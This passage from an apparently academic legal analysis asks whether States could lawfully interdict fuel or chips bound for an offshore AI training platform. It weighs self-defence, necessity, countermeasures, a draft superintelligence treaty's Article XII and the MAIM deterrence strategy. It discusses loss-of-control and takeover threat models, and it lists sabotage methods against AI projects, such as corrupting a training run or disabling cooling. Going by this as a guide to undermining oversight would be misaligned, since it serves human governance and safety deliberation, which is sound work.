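There is much less support for using force to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous capability. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it said would be used to make weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the Charter. American lawyers had earlier chosen not to justify the Cuban quarantine as self-defence, even though the missiles were already arriving.

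In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more flexible reading of imminence, under which States should also consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. The British government endorsed this approach in 2017. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups, which often have a record of attacks to judge them by.

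Even on this reading, cutting off fuel to a platform that has just taken on a 40-day supply would be hard to justify. Stopping the next tanker will not prevent an attack that is days away, and if the attack is months away, the State probably has time to approach Panama, Liberia and the Security Council. The argument is strongest when the tanks are nearly empty and the State can show that the operator needs this delivery to carry out the attack.

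### Necessity and the *Torrey Canyon*

A State can plead necessity without having suffered an attack or even a wrongful act. Under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, it may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the States to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community. A State cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the peril. Even if the plea succeeds, the State may have to pay compensation.

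The *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran aground on a reef off Cornwall in March 1967, outside Britain's territorial sea. Britain sprayed detergent on the oil while a salvage company tried to refloat the ship. When these efforts failed and the hull broke, British aircraft bombed the wreck for three days to burn the remaining oil. No State protested, although the government gave no formal legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else.

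Two years later, governments negotiated the 1969 Intervention Convention, which lets a coastal State act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution after a maritime casualty. Its definition of a ship includes floating craft other than those exploring or exploiting the seabed, so the treaty could cover a floating data center that was breaking up, but it would not cover a routine fuel delivery.

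A government that feared the AI on the platform more than the oil would have to rely on necessity in its general form, which requires an imminent peril. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had stopped work on a dam project because it feared for its drinking water. The ICJ said that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is already clear that it is certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because its fears were too uncertain and it had other ways to deal with them. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is far from certain and inevitable, though it might be a very good reason to regulate AI.

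In the *Saiga* case, which concerned diesel supplies, ITLOS rejected Guinea's plea of necessity. Guinea argued that it had to protect its tax revenue, but the tribunal found that extending its customs law into the EEZ was not the only way to do so. A State that stopped the platform's tanker would likewise have to explain why export controls, port bans and sanctions were not enough. If that State's own companies were training similar models, Panama could also argue that the State had helped to create the peril.

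The State could more easily show that it had not seriously harmed an essential interest of Panama, since it would only have delayed a cargo of diesel. But most lawyers doubt that necessity can excuse force against another State, because governments could then use it to avoid the limits in Article 51. The *Torrey Canyon* is weak evidence to the contrary, because Britain bombed an abandoned wreck, whereas the platform's tanker has a crew and a flag State that may object.

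### Countermeasures

A State may take countermeasures only against a State that has wronged it. If Panama broke a fishing treaty with France, France could suspend a duty it owed Panama until Panama complied. France would first have to ask Panama to stop, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

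Running AI chips at sea breaks no general rule of international law, so at present states usually have no prior wrongful act to justify countermeasures. A future treaty on AI chips could change this. If Panama joined one and knowingly let its tankers supply a forbidden platform, the other parties could take countermeasures against Panama. If Liberia alone broke the treaty, by keeping the platform on its register, they could suspend duties they owed to Liberia but could not stop a Panamanian ship.

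A State that tried to justify boarding the tanker as a countermeasure, suspending its duty to leave Panama's ships alone, could not threaten or use force, because Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility says that countermeasures may not affect the ban on either. The *Guyana/Suriname* tribunal rejected Suriname's defence that it was taking countermeasures against Guyanese drilling that it called unlawful, because its order to the rig had involved a threat of force. The tribunal added that Suriname could have used the dispute procedures in UNCLOS, including an urgent request to ITLOS for temporary measures. Even if a peaceful boarding could count as a countermeasure, officers would have to leave if the crew resisted, as the crew of the *Light* did.

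Governments can usually put pressure on Panama without this excuse. They can cut aid or close their ports to its tankers if no treaty forbids it, because an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation needs no justification.

### Article XII and the parties' consent

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims a right of self-defence against AI development itself. Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. A party may act on credible evidence that a State or other actor is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or intends to do so imminently. The possible "Protective Actions" include cyber operations, "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters" and military attacks on AI hardware.

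The article also requires a party, except in emergencies, to first try steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Any action it takes must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext to take territory or change a government.

A shipment of racks for the example platform would fall within the article. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a nearly identical Article XII and names the 72-chip rack as an example of a covered cluster. Neither draft mentions fuel. A party could still argue that the list of measures is open-ended, or that a tanker is an asset "directly enabling AI development", though diesel enables it only indirectly.

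The best argument for Article XII is that waiting for an attack could make defence impossible. Once copies of a finished model have left the platform, no navy could be sure of finding them all, so the last chance to stop the model might come during training or before the chips arrive. The possible harm is also far greater than in any earlier case of self-defence, since the paper's concern is human extinction. Both points favour early action under Bethlehem's approach to imminence.

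The main objection to a self-defence claim is that a training run is not an armed attack. It injures nobody, and its operator may have no wish to harm anyone. Losing control of the AI would resemble an accident more than an attack, so necessity fits better as a legal ground. A government could use the AI as a weapon, but that attack would still depend on later decisions, as it did with Iraq's reactor.

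The draft's limit on training makes this objection stronger. It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model. The companion text presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The example platform's chips are equal to about 60,000 H100s, each of which can perform 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second. At 50% efficiency, the platform would reach the limit within a working day:

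- Calculations per second: 60,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.5 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>
- Time to reach the limit: 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 33,000 seconds, or about 9 hours
- Total in 40 days: about 10<sup>26</sup>, or 100 times the limit

One delivery of diesel could therefore power a run 100 times larger than the treaty allows. But the paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the limit, and training it was not an attack on anyone. The paper sets the limit low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. A low limit is sensible for a safety rule, but crossing it is poor evidence that an attack is imminent.

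Parties to the treaty could consent to the interdiction of their ships, so they would not have to rely on self-defence against one another. If Panama joined, it could agree that other parties may board its tankers and seize chips from its cargo ships. Article XII would need more detail for this, since it sets no deadline for contacting the flag State and provides no right to compensation. The parties also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate for it.

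It is less certain that a State can consent in advance to being bombed. The African Union's founding treaty is a partial precedent, because it lets the Union intervene in a member State to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only after the Union's assembly decides to do so. Article XII instead lets a single party act on its own evidence, and the treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. That council would at first consist only of the United States and China. If it decided by consensus, as it does on inspections, either could block a finding against itself. The companion text's council of 15 decides by majority, which would be a better check.

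None of this would bind Panama if it stayed out of the treaty. Article XII is written to cover non-parties, and Article XV would keep States that leave the treaty subject to Protective Actions. The paper cites the 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had already left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those sanctions were binding because the Security Council ordered them, not because of that treaty. The paper's other examples include the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. These are good evidence that governments sometimes use sabotage and force against weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The companion text is offered as an illustration by people who say they "are not well-versed in international law".

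The treaty might still leave non-parties with little practical protection, since the United States and China could veto any Security Council response. But if the two agreed that a platform was dangerous enough to attack, they could ask the Council to authorise action against it. Authorisation would give them a much better legal basis than Article XII, but they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

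### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to sabotage dangerous AI projects whether or not a treaty allows it. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A State that wanted to race for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable its project first, so it might not try.

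They describe a series of escalating measures and advise governments to make the sequence clear to one another. The table shows how these measures apply to the platform in peacetime.

| Measure | Example against the platform | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the operator's messages | International law has no general ban |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run | May breach the flag State's rights; could be a countermeasure if the flag State had committed an earlier wrong |
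| Overt cyberattack | Disabling the cooling system so that racks burn out | Probably a use of force if the physical damage is serious |
| Physical attack | Firing a missile at the engine room | A use of force, lawful only in self-defence or with Security Council authority |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centers, or threatening assets unrelated to AI | The same, and harder to justify as proportionate |

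Stopping the tanker would be as visible as an overt cyberattack but would damage nothing on the platform. It could breach Panama's rights as well as Liberia's.

The case for MAIM is mainly practical. A government that believes a rival is about to gain permanent control over it, or to lose control of a superintelligence, is unlikely to wait for an ICJ judgment. If every government knows this, the threat may prevent the race without anyone carrying it out. The threat could also lead States to accept inspections, which would spare data centers that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could be enough.

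But a prediction that States will do something does not make it lawful, and the law covers threats as well as attacks. The ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the *Guyana/Suriname* tribunal quoted, that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. One of its examples was a threat meant to make another State follow or abandon a political or economic path. A warning to halt a training run or lose the data center closely fits that description, unless self-defence would justify the attack.

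Under MAIM, governments threaten to strike before an attack, whereas nuclear powers mostly threaten to retaliate after one, which they can at least describe as self-defence. Stating the MAIM threat more clearly may make it a better deterrent, but it also makes the threat harder to defend in law.

MAIM also fits two rival superpowers better than it fits a private platform. Each superpower has AI projects to lose, but Liberia and Panama may have none, so they could not retaliate in kind. The operator could lose everything it had built at sea. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centers far from cities so that an attack would not endanger the population. A platform in the middle of the ocean meets that condition, which might make a government more willing to attack it.
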